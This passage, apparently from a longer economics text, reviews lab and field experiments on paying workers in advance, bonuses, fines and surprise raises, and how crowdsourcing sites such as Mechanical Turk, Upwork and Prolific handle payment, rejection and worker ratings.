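In the experiments above, employers had to pay in advance. In *Fairness and Contract Design*, Fehr and colleagues let employers choose between paying in advance and another kind of contract. Students in Munich played ten rounds, each with a new partner whose past choices they could not see. Workers chose from the ten effort levels described earlier, and each additional level was worth another 10 tokens, or one euro, to the employer.

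There were two alternatives to the trust contract, which paid an unconditional wage. Under an incentive contract, the employer paid a wage and spent 10 on an inspection system that had a one-in-three chance of catching a worker who fell short. If she was caught, he could fine her up to 13. Under a bonus contract, the employer paid a wage and announced a bonus, but after seeing the worker's effort he could pay any bonus he liked, including none.

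If everyone is selfish, the incentive contract should earn the employer the most. The expected fine is at most 13/3, or about 4.33, which is enough to enforce an effort of 4, since that effort costs the worker 4. The employer pays a wage of 4 and earns 40 − 4 − 10 = 26. Under the other two contracts, the employer pays no wage, the worker chooses an effort of 1, and the employer earns 10.

### The advance against the fine

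In the first two sessions employers could offer only trust or incentive contracts. Of their 195 offers, 60 were trust contracts, with these results:

| Wage | Offers | Rejected | Minimum effort | More than minimum | Employer's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | 17 | 2 | 15 | 0 | 3.7 |
| 10 to 20 | 13 | 0 | 9 | 4 | −1.0 |
| Above 20 | 30 | 0 | 13 | 17 | −6.4 |
| All | 60 | 2 | 37 | 21 | −2.4 |

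Most workers who received more than 20 tokens put in more than the minimum effort, but the employers who paid them lost the most money. An extra 10 tokens in wages raised effort by about 0.4 of a level, which was worth only 4 tokens to the employer. Employers responded by offering fewer trust contracts, which fell from slightly more than half of the offers in the first round to less than a fifth in each of the last three.

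Incentive contracts also lost employers money, an average of 0.87, which is not significantly different from the loss on trust contracts. In 79 of the 135 incentive contracts, the employer asked for more effort than the fine could enforce, usually with a generous wage. Workers accepted 78 of these and made the minimum effort in 48, and employers lost 7.6 on average. The other 56 asked only for what the fine could enforce and earned employers an average of 8.6. Employers who gave up on trust contracts had to learn to ask for less effort as well as to threaten a fine, and the share of incentive contracts that asked only for enforceable effort rose from 10% in the first round to 64% in the last.

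Even 8.6 is far below the predicted 26. Workers rejected 8 of the 29 enforceable contracts that paid less than 10. They made the minimum effort in 12 of the 47 enforceable contracts they accepted, although the fine should have deterred them. At an effort of 4, shirking saved a worker 4 and cost her 4.33 on average, so she could punish a mean employer for a third of a token. An angry worker therefore loses very little by shirking if the deposit or fine is set just high enough to deter a selfish one.

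Other experiments are less favourable to fines. Casoria and Riedl report that when Fehr and Gächter let employers fine shirkers, wages and effort were lower than when employers relied on trust alone. Presenting the same incentive as a bonus that a shirker would lose, instead of a fine, raised effort considerably. *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2024) also reports that incentive contracts reduce what workers do voluntarily.

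### The voluntary bonus

In the next two sessions, employers could choose among all three contracts. None of their 230 offers was a trust contract. About 88% were bonus contracts, rising to 96% in the last round. Employers earned an average of 27 with a bonus contract and lost 9 with an incentive contract. Average effort was 5.2 with a bonus contract and mostly between 2 and 3 with an incentive contract. Workers also earned more with a bonus contract, 17.8 instead of 14.4.

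The average bonus was 10.4, on top of a wage of about 15, although a selfish employer would never pay one. Workers who chose effort levels 1 or 2 got no bonus on average, and those who chose the highest levels got close to 30. Each extra level of effort raised the bonus by about 2.86, more than the extra effort cost the worker at every step up to level 7. Working harder was still a risk, because employers paid no bonus in 34 of the 162 cases where a worker made more than the minimum effort.

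The students may have been following habits from real life, where a firm has a reputation to protect and a worker can more easily take the money without doing the work. To test this, Fehr and colleagues ran two more sessions in which a buyer paid a seller for a good, making the seller resemble the firm. If habit explained the results, payment in advance should have done better. Buyers offered 179 bonus contracts, 31 incentive contracts and again no trust contracts.

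These figures come from the 2005 working paper. The three contracts rank in the same order in Fehr and colleagues' 2007 article.

### Why the bonus beat the advance

Both contracts depend on someone being fair, yet one produced a loss of 2.4 and the other a profit of 27. Fehr and colleagues explain the difference with the simplified inequity-aversion model, in which 40% of people are fair-minded and the rest are selfish.

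When the wage is paid in advance, a fair-minded worker chooses the effort that gives both sides equal earnings, where 10e − w = w − c(e). An extra token of wage raises her effort by 2/(10 + c′), where c′ is the cost of one more level of effort. This is at most 2/11, or about 0.18. Only 40% of workers respond, so average effort rises by about 0.07 and the employer gets back roughly 0.7 of the extra token he spends, compared with 0.4 for the Munich employers.

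If the worker instead moves first and hopes for a bonus, a fair-minded employer shares the gain equally, so one more level of effort that costs the worker c′ raises the bonus by (10 + c′)/2. With a 40% chance of meeting such an employer, a level that costs 2 brings in 2.4 on average, and a level that costs 3 brings in 2.6. A selfish worker therefore stops at level 7, because the next level costs 3 instead of 2. Selfish workers make most of the effort in this model. Fair-minded workers choose only level 2, because they would hate to work hard for an employer who then paid nothing.

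Under this rule, the person with less at stake should trust first. To get an effort of 7 with an advance, the employer must pay 40, which is the worker's cost of 10 plus half of the surplus of 60. With a bonus, the worker risks only her cost of 10. Her cost is always less than the fair wage, so in the model, the advance never ranks above the bonus, whatever the mix of people.

In the model, a larger advance can also make the expected bonus too small to motivate effort. For an effort of 7, a fair-minded employer who has already paid w adds a bonus of 40 − w, so the worker expects 0.4 × (40 − w). This covers her effort cost of 10 only if w is 15 or less, which is about what employers paid. In the data, each extra token of wage reduced the later bonus by about 0.3 tokens.

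The model predicts an average effort of 5, close to the actual 5.2. It fits the bonuses less well than Fehr and colleagues suggest. They count the actual average bonus of about 10 as a match, but the model predicts an average of 10 only for workers who choose an effort of 7. The other 40% of workers, who are fair-minded, get nothing, so the predicted average across all workers is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and real employers were more generous than that.

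### Why the 1993 payoffs favoured an advance

In the 1993 experiment, an employer whose worker chose the minimum effort of 0.1 lost only 1 token of income for every 10 he added to the wage, compared with all 10 in the Munich experiment. Andreoni objects that the 1993 formula isn't a proper profit function, because a firm pays the wage in full however little the worker does. Under that formula, a higher wage costs the employer less when the worker shirks, so an employer who expects shirking has little reason not to try one.

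The employers' profits in the 1993 experiment depended on a formula that protected them from shirking. If they had paid their wages in full, they would have made 126 × 0.45 − 72 = −15.3 at the average wage and effort, instead of about 24, though workers might have behaved differently under that formula. Under the 1993 rules, the model with 40% fair-minded people predicts an average wage of 63 and an effort of 0.46, close to the actual 72 and 0.45, so the two experiments don't require different assumptions about how fair people are.

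### Bonuses at the start, middle or end of a job

Boosey and Goerg (2018), in *The Timing of Discretionary Bonuses*, tested the timing of bonuses with real work. Students at Florida State University added up tables of numbers for two 20-minute periods and could browse the internet instead at any time. Each worker had a fixed wage of 150 points, and each finished table gave the manager 10 points and the worker nothing. The manager kept 100 points of his own and could pay a single bonus of 50. Depending on the session, he made that decision before the work, between the two periods or after the work. A control group had no bonus.

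Even the control group did some of the tables, though their pay was fixed and they would receive nothing more. This goes against the strict prediction that selfish workers would do none, but some students may have preferred sums to browsing.

Managers paid the bonus 50% to 60% of the time when they decided at the start or in the middle, but only 18% of the time when they decided at the end. Output was highest when the decision came in the middle, because workers did more in the first period to show that they could be trusted, and the manager could still hope for more work in return for the bonus. Average output with a bonus at the start or the end was no different from output with no bonus.

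The average for the early bonus combines two opposite reactions. Workers who got the bonus did more work than the control group, while those who knew the manager could have paid it early but hadn't did substantially less. Boosey and Goerg think workers come to expect the bonus and resent not getting it. A requester who can pay in advance may therefore lose by choosing not to, which would not happen with a selfish worker.

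The bonus rules differed between the two experiments, which may explain why the late bonus had a weak result in Florida despite the Munich findings. A Munich employer could match the bonus to the worker's effort. The Florida manager had to pay 50 points or nothing, and he started 50 points behind the worker. If he paid, they had equal points only once she had finished 15 tables, so even a fair-minded manager had reason to withhold the bonus if she finished fewer. Trusting the payer to pay later works better when he can pay a small amount for a small effort.

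### How much of the selfish prediction survives

In almost every version of the game, workers did more for higher wages, contrary to the predictions that every worker shirks and that the wage doesn't affect her effort. But a large group made the minimum effort, consistent with the dominance proof. In Munich, 37 of the 58 workers who accepted a trust contract did so, and in Ohio between a fifth and roughly a third of workers did so in nearly every round.

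The experiments support the advice to the requester better than they support the description of the worker. When employers could lose the whole wage, those who paid generous advances lost money, and those with another option stopped offering them. In Munich, 36% of workers did more than the minimum. If the same share of workers did the task in the running example, the requester would lose an average of 1.4 per task. This comparison is rough because the Munich workers could do part of a job, which the requester's worker cannot.

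The prediction that people act selfishly is least accurate about payment after completion. Most of the Munich employers voluntarily paid for finished work, and workers who relied on this payment earned more than those threatened with a fine. However, these employers could see exactly how much effort they had received, the workers were students in the same building, and only a few euros were at stake.

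## Field evidence on whether workers paid in advance shirk

Workers in field experiments do real work, such as typing words from photographs for four hours, while a student in a lab experiment who picks a high effort number from a printed schedule gives up only a few tokens. In a natural field experiment, the workers also don't know that anyone is studying them. Most such experiments on generous pay vary how much workers get or how the employer presents it, and very few vary when the money arrives.

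### Varying the share of the wage paid upfront

The most direct test comes from List and Momeni's *Leveraging Upfront Payments to Curb Employee Misbehavior* (2019; journal version 2020). They hired more than 2,000 workers from an online labour market for a task that offered chances both to cheat and to do the employer a favour, and examined how behaviour changed with the share of the total wage paid upfront.

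In List and Momeni's theory, paying upfront can increase cheating by making workers feel they have less to lose, but it can also reduce cheating if workers see the payment as a gift. They found a gift effect, though each additional portion of the wage paid upfront added less to it than the one before. They conclude that small upfront payments are a cost-effective way for employers to curb misbehaviour.

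The running example shows why a concave effect favours a small advance, though the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose the requester pays a share s of the 5 at the start and the rest on completion, and that he catches 36% of shirkers and refuses them the rest. Shirking then costs the worker 0.36 × 5(1 − s), or 1.8(1 − s), on average. Suppose too that the advance leaves her feeling an obligation worth 1.5√s to her, which grows with s but more and more slowly. She works if

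1.8(1 − s) + 1.5√s ≥ 2.

With no advance, the left side is 1.8, and she shirks. With an advance of 1, it is 1.44 + 0.67 = 2.11, and she works. She shirks if he pays half the price upfront, which lowers the left side to 1.96, or all of it, which lowers it to 1.5. She works for any advance between about 0.14 and 2.22. If her sense of obligation grew in proportion to the advance, as 1.5s, the left side would be 1.8 − 0.3s, and no advance would help.

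A small advance also limits what the requester can lose. Suppose he pays workers 5 for finishing a task and makes a profit of 5 on each finished task. If he pays only on completion and half of 100 workers finish, he earns 50 × 5 = 250. If he pays 1 of the 5 upfront, he loses 1 on each worker who doesn't finish, so he earns more than 250 if at least 59 finish. If he pays the whole 5 upfront, more than 75 must finish.

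This is good evidence for paying a small part of the wage early, but rather weak evidence about paying all of it early, because a worker who has received a fifth of her wage is still owed four-fifths. As long as cheating puts the rest at risk, even a selfish worker has a reason not to cheat. A purely selfish worker would not show the gift effect, since an advance gives her no financial reason to cheat less.

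### Workers who take the advance and leave

In a companion experiment, List and Momeni paid workers partly upfront and varied the employer's message. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Can Backfire*, they hired more than 3,000 people on Mechanical Turk to transcribe images and used the advance to tempt them to misbehave. Workers could cheat by keeping the advance without finishing the job, or by falsely reporting images as unreadable to avoid typing. The second is easier to interpret than ordinary low effort because a false report is a lie, not just careless work.

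Workers who read that the firm would donate to UNICEF's education charity were 20% more likely to cheat than workers who did not. When the firm described the donation as made "on behalf of the workers", the number of cheaters rose by 30%. The published article, *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires*, reports a 24% increase in shirkers in a sample of more than 1,500. The quality of the transcriptions did not change significantly.

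A donation to UNICEF does not change the worker's payoffs in the one-shot game, so the dominance proof implies that it should make no difference. Evidently some workers holding an advance were close to indifferent between cheating and not cheating, and a sentence in the instructions was enough to make them cheat. The firm's generosity made them behave worse, which is the opposite of gift exchange. List and Momeni explain the result by moral licensing, the tendency of people who feel they have done something good to allow themselves a lapse. The effect was largest when workers themselves got credit for the donation, which fits this explanation.

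In a second experiment, the donation came partly out of wages. Cheating rose by 25% when the firm redirected 5% of the wage to charity, and by 53% when it redirected 29%. Some of the increase may be resentment, since the workers earned less. But at 5% the pay cut was small and cheating rose about as much as in the first experiment, so resentment can't explain much of it.

### Ratings and rejected work

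An experiment on an online labour market is not necessarily a one-shot game. Even if the requester never hires the worker again, he can reject her work, and other requesters may hold that against her. *Tactical Patterns for Grassroots Urban Repair* (2020) quotes one Mechanical Turk worker as saying that "Rejections are very serious for workers". Another, who had no other income, wrote that a rejection would hurt her chances of getting better-paid surveys.

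*Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (2026) makes the same point about Prolific, a similar site. Workers there typed sentences for five minutes and chose between a fixed payment (10 or 15 cents, depending on their group) and 3 cents per correct sentence. Those on the fixed payment earned nothing extra by typing, but the threat of rejection still gave them a reason to meet a minimum standard.

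The threat of losing future tasks works like a deposit. With a 50% chance of rejection, losing future tasks worth 4 would be enough to deter a selfish worker from shirking, even if she has already been paid in full.

Any fear of a bad record does little to undermine List and Momeni's result on whether a small advance reduces cheating. That fear applied to every group, so it can't by itself explain why people who received different shares upfront behaved differently. It matters much more for the total amount of cheating. The same advances might lead to far more cheating among people with new accounts, or in a market that keeps no records.

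It is also hard to tell from bad work whether a worker shirked. In early trials for *Tactical Patterns*, some workers left a jumble of objects on the screen, and the researchers could not tell whether they had made no effort or had been unable to use the software. The researchers later required "master" status, which workers keep only if they pass continued review. This kind of screening gets better work, but it does so by selecting the people with the most to lose from a rejection.

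### Raises before the work begins

In a larger group of experiments, workers receive more money than they agreed to. These experiments vary the size of the pay or how it comes about, but not its timing, so they test whether generosity increases effort and don't show the effect of paying in advance. They are still relevant to the third view, because the pay doesn't rise with output.

Gneezy and List (2006), in *Putting Behavioral Economics to Work*, hired roughly 40 people either to enter data for a university library or to raise money door to door for a research centre. Some got a raise just before they started. Those workers did considerably more than the others for the first few hours, but after that there was no difference. Gneezy and List calculate that, with the same budget, paying everyone the market wage would have got more data entered and more money raised.

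A serious objection to laboratory experiments is that their sessions may be too short to show the effect fading. If goodwill wears off within a few hours, an experiment that lasts less than two will tend to overstate it. But most crowdsourcing tasks also take less than a few hours, so the goodwill from a gift could last for the whole job.

### Three dollars, four dollars, and three plus one

A raise increases workers' pay and also surprises them. Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2016), in *When 3+1 > 4*, separated the two effects on oDesk, a freelancing site and forerunner of Upwork. They picked 540 data-entry workers at random from 17,482 who met their criteria, and invited them to spend four hours typing CAPTCHAs from photographs. CAPTCHAs are the distorted text that websites use to tell people from programs.

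The employer offered one group $3 an hour and another $4. A third group accepted at $3 and then learned that the budget was bigger than expected and the rate would be $4. All three groups read that this was a one-time job and that the employer did not expect to have more work. Even $3 was generous, since the typical experienced worker in the sample had averaged about $1.50 an hour in earlier jobs.

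Of the 540, 266 took the job. Gilchrist and colleagues left out 12 who did not complete the four hours and 24 who got past the time limit because of a technical fault. The other 230 produced these results:

| | $3 | $4 | $3 + $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 110 | 62 | 58 |
| Average number of correct words | 792 | 792 | 938 |
| Pay for four hours | $12 | $16 | $16 |
| Pay per 100 correct words | $1.51 | $2.02 | $1.70 |

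A higher wage alone did not increase output. When part of that same wage came as a surprise raise, workers produced an average of 146 more words each, an increase of nearly a fifth, with no loss of accuracy. The effect did not fade. Workers who got the surprise raise were ahead by 33 words in the first quarter of their working time and by 43 in the last.

Selection doesn't seem to explain the difference. Among people with experience on the site, about 95% accepted regardless of the wage offered, so the $4 offer probably didn't attract many weaker workers who would have turned down $3. Gilchrist and colleagues also reran the comparison counting everyone who declined as having typed nothing, and output was still 115 words higher with the surprise raise than with the plain $4 offer.

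Inequity aversion can't account for this, because it depends only on final earnings, not on how the $4 was paid. The result fits better with a theory by Hart and Moore that Gilchrist and colleagues cite, in which the contract sets what a worker regards as normal and she reacts to departures from it. On this account, a generous posted price only sets a generous norm. To get extra effort for the extra money, a requester would have to post a lower price and then pay more than he promised. This would presumably stop working once workers came to expect the extra pay.

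The raise was worth the money compared with offering $4 an hour from the start, because it cost the same and got more done. Compared with paying $3 an hour, its value is doubtful. Gilchrist and colleagues describe gifts as roughly as efficient as hiring more workers, but the averages in the table don't support that. The raise cost $4 per worker and produced 146 extra words, or about $2.73 per 100 words, while hiring more people at $3 an hour would have cost $1.51 per 100.

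The more favourable reading may come from their second calculation, which uses the logarithm of each worker's output and gives an increase of about 33%, the same as the increase in cost. Logarithms measure proportional changes, so a slow worker who speeds up by a given percentage counts for as much as a fast worker who does the same, although she adds fewer words. Total output is therefore the better measure for an employer who wants words. The estimate in words is also imprecise. Its standard error is 68 words, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 280 words, a range that includes the 264 words at which the raise would break even.

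The raise did lower the cost per 100 words, from $1.66 to $1.44, among experienced workers whose previous wages were below the median, because their output rose from 723 words to 1,112. But these figures come from 35 workers at $3 and 16 with the raise, and Gilchrist and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between such subgroups are not statistically significant.

The job was a one-off with this employer, but the workers kept their oDesk ratings. The site also logged their hours and took screenshots about every ten minutes, so nobody could take the $16 without working, though they could type slowly. Even the $3 group typed more than three correct words a minute, which is a good deal more effort than predicted for selfish workers, but concern for their ratings may explain it.

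### Why the results on raises disagree

Gilchrist and colleagues list several experiments, including one by Costança Esteves-Sorenson and Rosario Macera, in which undergraduates hired for short jobs responded mildly or not at all to a gift. Kube, Maréchal and Puppe found that a non-monetary gift had a significant effect, while a gift of money did little. Bruce Shearer and Charles Bellemare, by contrast, found that a surprise one-day payment raised output at a tree-planting firm. Cohn, Fehr and Goette found that a raise had an effect only on people who thought their original wage was unfairly low.

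One explanation is that students have little idea of what data-entry jobs normally pay, so they can't tell when a wage is generous. The oDesk results weakly support this. The surprise raise increased output from 773 words to 973 among experienced workers, but only from 834 to 862 among those with no experience on the site.

Another possibility is that output in some jobs hardly responds to anything. *Estimating Social Preferences and Gift Exchange at Work* (DellaVigna, List and colleagues, 2021) reports three field experiments designed around this problem. They varied the employer's earnings from the work, his gifts, and workers' own pay rates, with the response to pay rates serving as a baseline for the other responses. Suppose an extra cent per unit for the worker raises her output by 10 units, while an extra 10 cents per unit for the employer raises it by 5. She then values a cent of his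 at a twentieth of a cent of her own. She would not do the job in the running example, which requires her to value each unit he receives at a fifth of one of hers. If her own pay rate didn't affect her output either, a gift's failure to raise output would be little evidence about her goodwill.

Gifts may also do more to prevent bad behaviour than to increase output. Flory, Leibbrandt and List (2016), in *The Effects of Wage Contracts on Workplace Misbehaviors*, studied a call centre where some workers' pay depended on their performance relative to co-workers. This raised productivity compared with a fixed wage, but also led to considerable cheating and sabotage of co-workers. An unexpected bonus substantially reduced the misbehaviour. List and Momeni found something similar with advances, and in both studies some pay still depended on performance or was yet to come.

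### An advance the worker can lose

An advance that the requester can take back is in effect a deposit funded by the requester. Essl, Friedrich and colleagues studied penalty contracts in the laboratory. Under these contracts, a worker starts with the full sum and loses part of it for poor results. They suggest that such contracts may be effective because workers see the cash handed over beforehand.

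Wording alone seems to have less effect. An online requester can credit a worker's account and threaten to debit it, but can't hand over cash. Adena, Janowska-Widomska and Harke (2026), in *Motivating Crowdworkers with Nonmonetary Incentives and Payment Framing*, found in a large experiment that describing pay as something workers could lose was somewhat more effective than describing it as something they could gain. Automatic messages such as "Great work!" made workers more satisfied with the job, but overall neither praise nor wording had much effect on performance.

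### Wages that arrive late

*Working Without Wages* (Musa and Sonnenstuhl, 2025) offers evidence on whether paying workers late prevents shirking. Musa and Sonnenstuhl set up a firm in Lagos and hired 300 people for about three months to label pictures of Lego bricks. The firm told 267 of them in their terms of employment that they had a 10% to 50% chance of not getting their salary in any pay cycle. It then withheld salaries at random, for up to three two-week cycles in a row. Everyone eventually received the full amount with interest, but the workers didn't know at the time that they would.

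The researchers had generated the pictures themselves, so they knew every correct label. The firm also told workers that mistakes on pictures with noisy backgrounds would be particularly costly, which gave angry workers an easy way to retaliate.

Workers who were owed money did slightly better work. Their score for correct labels rose by 0.5%, and the number of pictures they labelled without any error rose by 5.6%, from roughly 10 in every 100 to 10.6. They did no worse on the costly pictures, and their absences and hours did not change meaningfully.

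Musa and Sonnenstuhl explain this by arguing that a worker who is owed wages wants to keep her job because she is more likely to collect them if she stays. Suppose the worker in the running example is owed 5 from the last job, thinks there is a 90% chance that the employer will pay it if she stays, and would raise her chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points if she shirked. Leaving aside later wages, her expected loss from shirking is 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, so she works. If she thinks the chance of being paid is only 70%, her expected loss falls to 1.75, and she shirks.

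The same tension appears in their model, where a worker's effort first rises and then falls as unpaid wages pile up, because she has more to collect but less confidence that she will be paid. The initial rise depends on weak courts. If she could recover the money whether or not she kept the job, the debt would give her no reason to please the employer, and in their simulation with strong enforcement, effort falls from the start. Consistent with this account, the improvement came mostly from workers with poor alternatives, for whom losing the job or the back pay would hurt most.

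The arrears worked as a deposit because the job went on, so none of this helps a requester in a one-shot game. The experiment may also understate resentment, because employers who withhold wages don't usually announce it beforehand. Musa and Sonnenstuhl warned workers for ethical reasons, and they concede that the warning is a limitation.

Musa and Sonnenstuhl surveyed 1,279 workers in Lagos and found that 30% had experienced late, partial or missing wages. Only 19% of those affected left the job, and almost none went to a court or a union. Musa and Sonnenstuhl call this failure to pay as agreed moral hazard on the firm's side. It corresponds to the requester's temptation to withhold payment when the worker is paid after completion. Yet only 4% of the workers reported getting nothing at all. Since workers can hardly enforce payment, most employers must keep their word for some other reason,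 such as reputation, the need for staff or decency.

The risk of late payment also deters some people from taking a job, an effect that doesn't appear in the output of people already at work. Musa and Sonnenstuhl approached people who were not responding to job advertisements and guaranteed some of them payment on time, through an automated system with the money already in the bank. The guarantee raised the share who turned up to take the job by 11 percentage points, or about a quarter. Among people who had answered an advertisement, more than 95% turned up whatever the terms. The extra recruits were no more productive than the others, so the firm lost very little by being unreliable, which they estimated at about 0.2% of productivity. Workers, however, valued reliable pay at more than 30% of the monthly minimum wage.

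Those extra recruits offer some evidence about who takes an advance. Greater certainty of payment did not attract many people who meant to do nothing. But the recruits had to spend seven and a half hours a day in an office to earn the salary, while a stranger who collects 5 through a website has no such requirement.

The date of payment can affect effort even when the employer is sure to pay. *Self-Control at Work* reports a year-long experiment with full-time data-entry workers, in which output rose as their randomly assigned payday approached. Some of these workers chose contracts that cut their pay for low output and offered nothing extra for high output. Someone who only wants money has no reason to choose such a contract, but someone who expects to slack off tomorrow might choose it as a reason to keep working. The workers who responded most to paydays also tended to respond most to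 these contracts.

Such a worker may sincerely intend to do the job when she takes the 5 in advance, but then put it off each day because she has no payday ahead to motivate her. A requester would see the same missing work as if she had planned to cheat him. Unlike a cheat, though, she might gladly agree to a deposit or a later payment.

### Comparing the studies

| Study | What varied | Was the job one-off? | Measure of effort | Did the extra effort cover its cost? |
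|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Momeni | Share of the wage paid upfront | Hired online, where workers may have records to protect | Cheating and reciprocation on a task that allowed both | Yes, for small shares |
| Gneezy and List | A raise just before work | Short jobs | Data entered and money raised | No |
| Gilchrist and colleagues | $3, $4, or $3 plus $1 | Yes for the employer, but workers kept their ratings | Correct words in four hours | Compared with $4, yes; compared with $3, probably not |
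| Musa and Sonnenstuhl | Whether the firm owed wages | No, it lasted months | Correct labels on pictures | Small gain for the firm, at the workers' expense |
| *Self-Control at Work* | Date of payday | No, it lasted a year | Output of data entry | Moving a payday needs no higher wage |

Paying part of the wage in advance can be profitable with a much smaller increase in output than a raise requires. A raise of a third has to increase output by a third before it beats hiring more people at the old wage, and goodwill seldom has that large an effect. Paying a fifth of the wage at the start of the job leaves the wage bill the same, apart from the money lost to people who disappear. That is probably why List and Momeni judged advances favourably and Gneezy and List judged raises unfavourably, although both pairs found that workers respond to gifts. John List worked on both experiments, so the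 different conclusions don't reflect a divide between rival schools. The case for small advances still depends heavily on one experiment by one team.

None of these experiments reproduces the game from the dominance proof, in which a stranger with no record to protect receives the whole price and can leave with it. They also don't measure whether more than half of the workers paid in advance will do the task, which the requester in the running example needs to know. He can't infer it from an 18% rise in typed words among people whose hours the site was logging.

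## Can platforms check the work and keep track of the worker?

A requester can tie pay to results only if someone can judge the work. The prospect of future jobs can discourage low effort, but only if the worker keeps the same identity from one job to the next. Crowdsourcing sites offer ways to judge work and track workers, with mixed success.

### When the money moves

Mechanical Turk closed on September 30, 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). In its last months, under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, requesters normally bought credits to cover workers' pay and the site's fees, though Amazon let some pay by invoice afterwards. The credits still belonged to the requesters until they approved the work. If they rejected it for "good cause", they owed the worker nothing, and Amazon took no part in disputes.

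Upwork and Prolific still operate. Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work* explains that on a fixed-price contract, the requester deposits the price of each stage of a job before work on it begins. On an hourly contract, Upwork bills him each week for the time the worker has logged, and he has five days to object, according to Upwork's *How to file a dispute about a freelancer's hours*. Prolific, whose requesters are mostly researchers running surveys and experiments, deducts the payment from the researcher's balance when he approves an answer.

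| | Requester's commitment beforehand | Time to review | If he does nothing | If he refuses to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk, until 2026 | Credits for pay and fees, or an invoice later | Up to 30 days | Site approves the work | Worker can only ask him to reconsider |
| Upwork, fixed price | Deposit for each stage | 14 days | Upwork releases the deposit | Worker has 7 days to contest it; arbitration may follow |
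| Upwork, hourly | Billing method on file | 5 days after the billing week | Upwork pays for the logged hours | Worker has 3 days to respond; Upwork then reviews the log |
| Prolific | Balance with the site | 21 days | Site approves the work | Worker writes to him, waits 7 days, then appeals to Prolific |

Few workers on these sites therefore face a pure advance. When the worker chooses her effort, she doesn't yet have the money, so the price itself does the job of a deposit. As before, let q be the chance that she loses her pay if she shirks and r the chance that she loses it by mistake after honest work. If a rejection also costs her future jobs worth R, she makes high effort when

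(q − r)(p + R) ≥ c.

With p = 5, c = 2 and no reputation at stake, q has to exceed r by 0.4. That gap is not very hard to achieve, as long as somebody checks the work.

Arbitration on Upwork resembles the EFF mechanism, except that the two sides usually split the arbitrator's fee, whereas under EFF whoever lied pays it. If only one side pays, that side gets the deposit, and if neither does, the deposit goes back to the requester. An honest worker who wins still pays half the fee, so she can't gain by fighting for a price of 5 when half the fee is more than 5. A requester who calls good work bad on such a small job can therefore expect to get his money back.

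### The cases closest to an advance

A requester who approves everything is in effect paying in advance, even if the money arrives three weeks later. Prolific's *Submissions guide* mentions that some customers like to begin with automatic approval to keep things simple. *Boomerang* (Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues, 2019) reports that many requesters on Mechanical Turk never rejected even terrible work, because they didn't want to deal with the complaints. Unconditional payment was probably more common there than the site's rules suggest.

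Hourly pay on Upwork comes close for a different reason. A requester can dispute the hours but not the quality of the work. According to Upwork's *How Hourly Payment Protection works for freelancers*, the platform guarantees a worker's pay only if she runs a tracker that takes screenshots, describes what she is doing in memos and keeps up an adequate level of activity. Under this procedure, she risks losing pay for being idle but not for working steadily and badly.

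The requester's main protection is that he can end the contract early. If the price of 5 covers five weeks and he ends the contract after the worker shirks for the first week, she makes 1 instead of the 3 she could have made by finishing the job. She could still shirk in the last week, though.

Upwork also permits a real advance, and its guide *Review and pay for fixed-price contracts and milestones* lists paying early among the requester's options. On the company's forum, Ed G (2023) told a requester that he could send a freelancer a $70 down payment through the site, but without payment protection. When Charlie M (2018) asked on the forum whether it was normal for a freelancer to want the first stage's money before starting, the answer was to release funds only after reviewing the work. Forum threads can't show how often requesters agree to such demands or how often they regret it.

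### Good work that requesters reject

*Taking a HIT* (McInnis, Cosley and colleagues, 2016) analysed what 391 American workers on Mechanical Turk had written about the 2012 version of the site's participation agreement. (A HIT, or human intelligence task, was the site's name for a job.) Of their 1,092 comments, 437 concerned rejected work. But the researchers had specifically asked about the right to reject work without paying and about who owns rejected work, and those two topics drew 303 of the 437. The count therefore doesn't measure how often requesters rejected good work.

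Workers generally accepted rejection for careless work but objected to losing pay for reasons unrelated to effort. One requester refused to pay because a worker had entered an "old code", though it was the code the survey had displayed. Another complained that a worker had skipped the translation section of a survey that had no such section. A third admitted that he hadn't known what he was doing, but let the rejection stand and kept the data. The agreement gave requesters ownership even of work they rejected, so a requester who refused to pay could get the full 10.

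Mistakes of this kind raise r, the chance that honest work is wrongly rejected. An honest worker expects p − c − r(p + R) from a job, so she takes it only if r is no more than (p − c)/(p + R). The prospect of losing her reputation discourages shirking, but it also makes honest work riskier. In the example, she would accept a 60% chance of wrongful rejection if she had no reputation to lose, but only 20% if each rejection also lost her future work worth 10.

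One faulty task could do lasting damage to a worker's approval rate. If a worker with 990 approvals from 1,000 tasks does a batch of 100 for a requester whose survey is broken, and he rejects them all, her rate drops from 99% to 90%. She then needs 1,100 approvals in a row to get back to 95%, the cut-off Gaikwad and colleagues used to recruit workers for one of their experiments.

Workers protected themselves by avoiding unfamiliar requesters, choosing short tasks with clear instructions, and looking up names on Turkopticon, a site where workers rated requesters. Some also tailored their work to pass the check. One used a character counter and wrote 50 characters more than the minimum. Another complained that many workers spent hours researching how to avoid unfair rejections, and thought honest requesters would otherwise have got more good work. A bad check can therefore lower quality even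 among workers who intend to do the job.

The same defences put some pressure on requesters. A programming error once broke a task that McInnis and colleagues had posted. Within minutes, 36 workers had emailed them and the team's Turkopticon ratings had fallen sharply. They withdrew the task and answered everyone, and by the end of the day their ratings were higher than before. A less scrupulous requester could open a new account instead, and several workers suspected that some requesters did this. The 2012 agreement limited workers, but not requesters, to one account. The final version of the agreement barred both from registering with several Amazon accounts.

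On Mechanical Turk, requesters could reverse a rejection within 30 days of the submission, but nobody could make them do it. TurkerView built a tool that helped workers appeal by writing formal complaints and attaching screenshots. According to Prolific's *What do I do if my study was rejected?*, the company itself can remove an unfair rejection from a worker's record and may make sure she gets paid.

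Prolific also advises researchers to consider paying people who have clearly tried, even if their data are unusable, and to reject those who made little effort or failed several attention checks. In effect, it asks researchers to pay for effort, which they can't see and must infer from signs such as those checks and completion time. According to Prolific's *Why was my submission rejected?*, researchers may reject answers that arrive much faster than expected. This policy keeps r low, but it also lets through workers who do just enough to look as if they tried.

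### Ratings that hardly separate good workers from bad

A requester who approves bad work misleads the next requester but usually faces no consequences. Gaikwad and colleagues point out that approval rates on Mechanical Turk were often above 97% regardless of quality.

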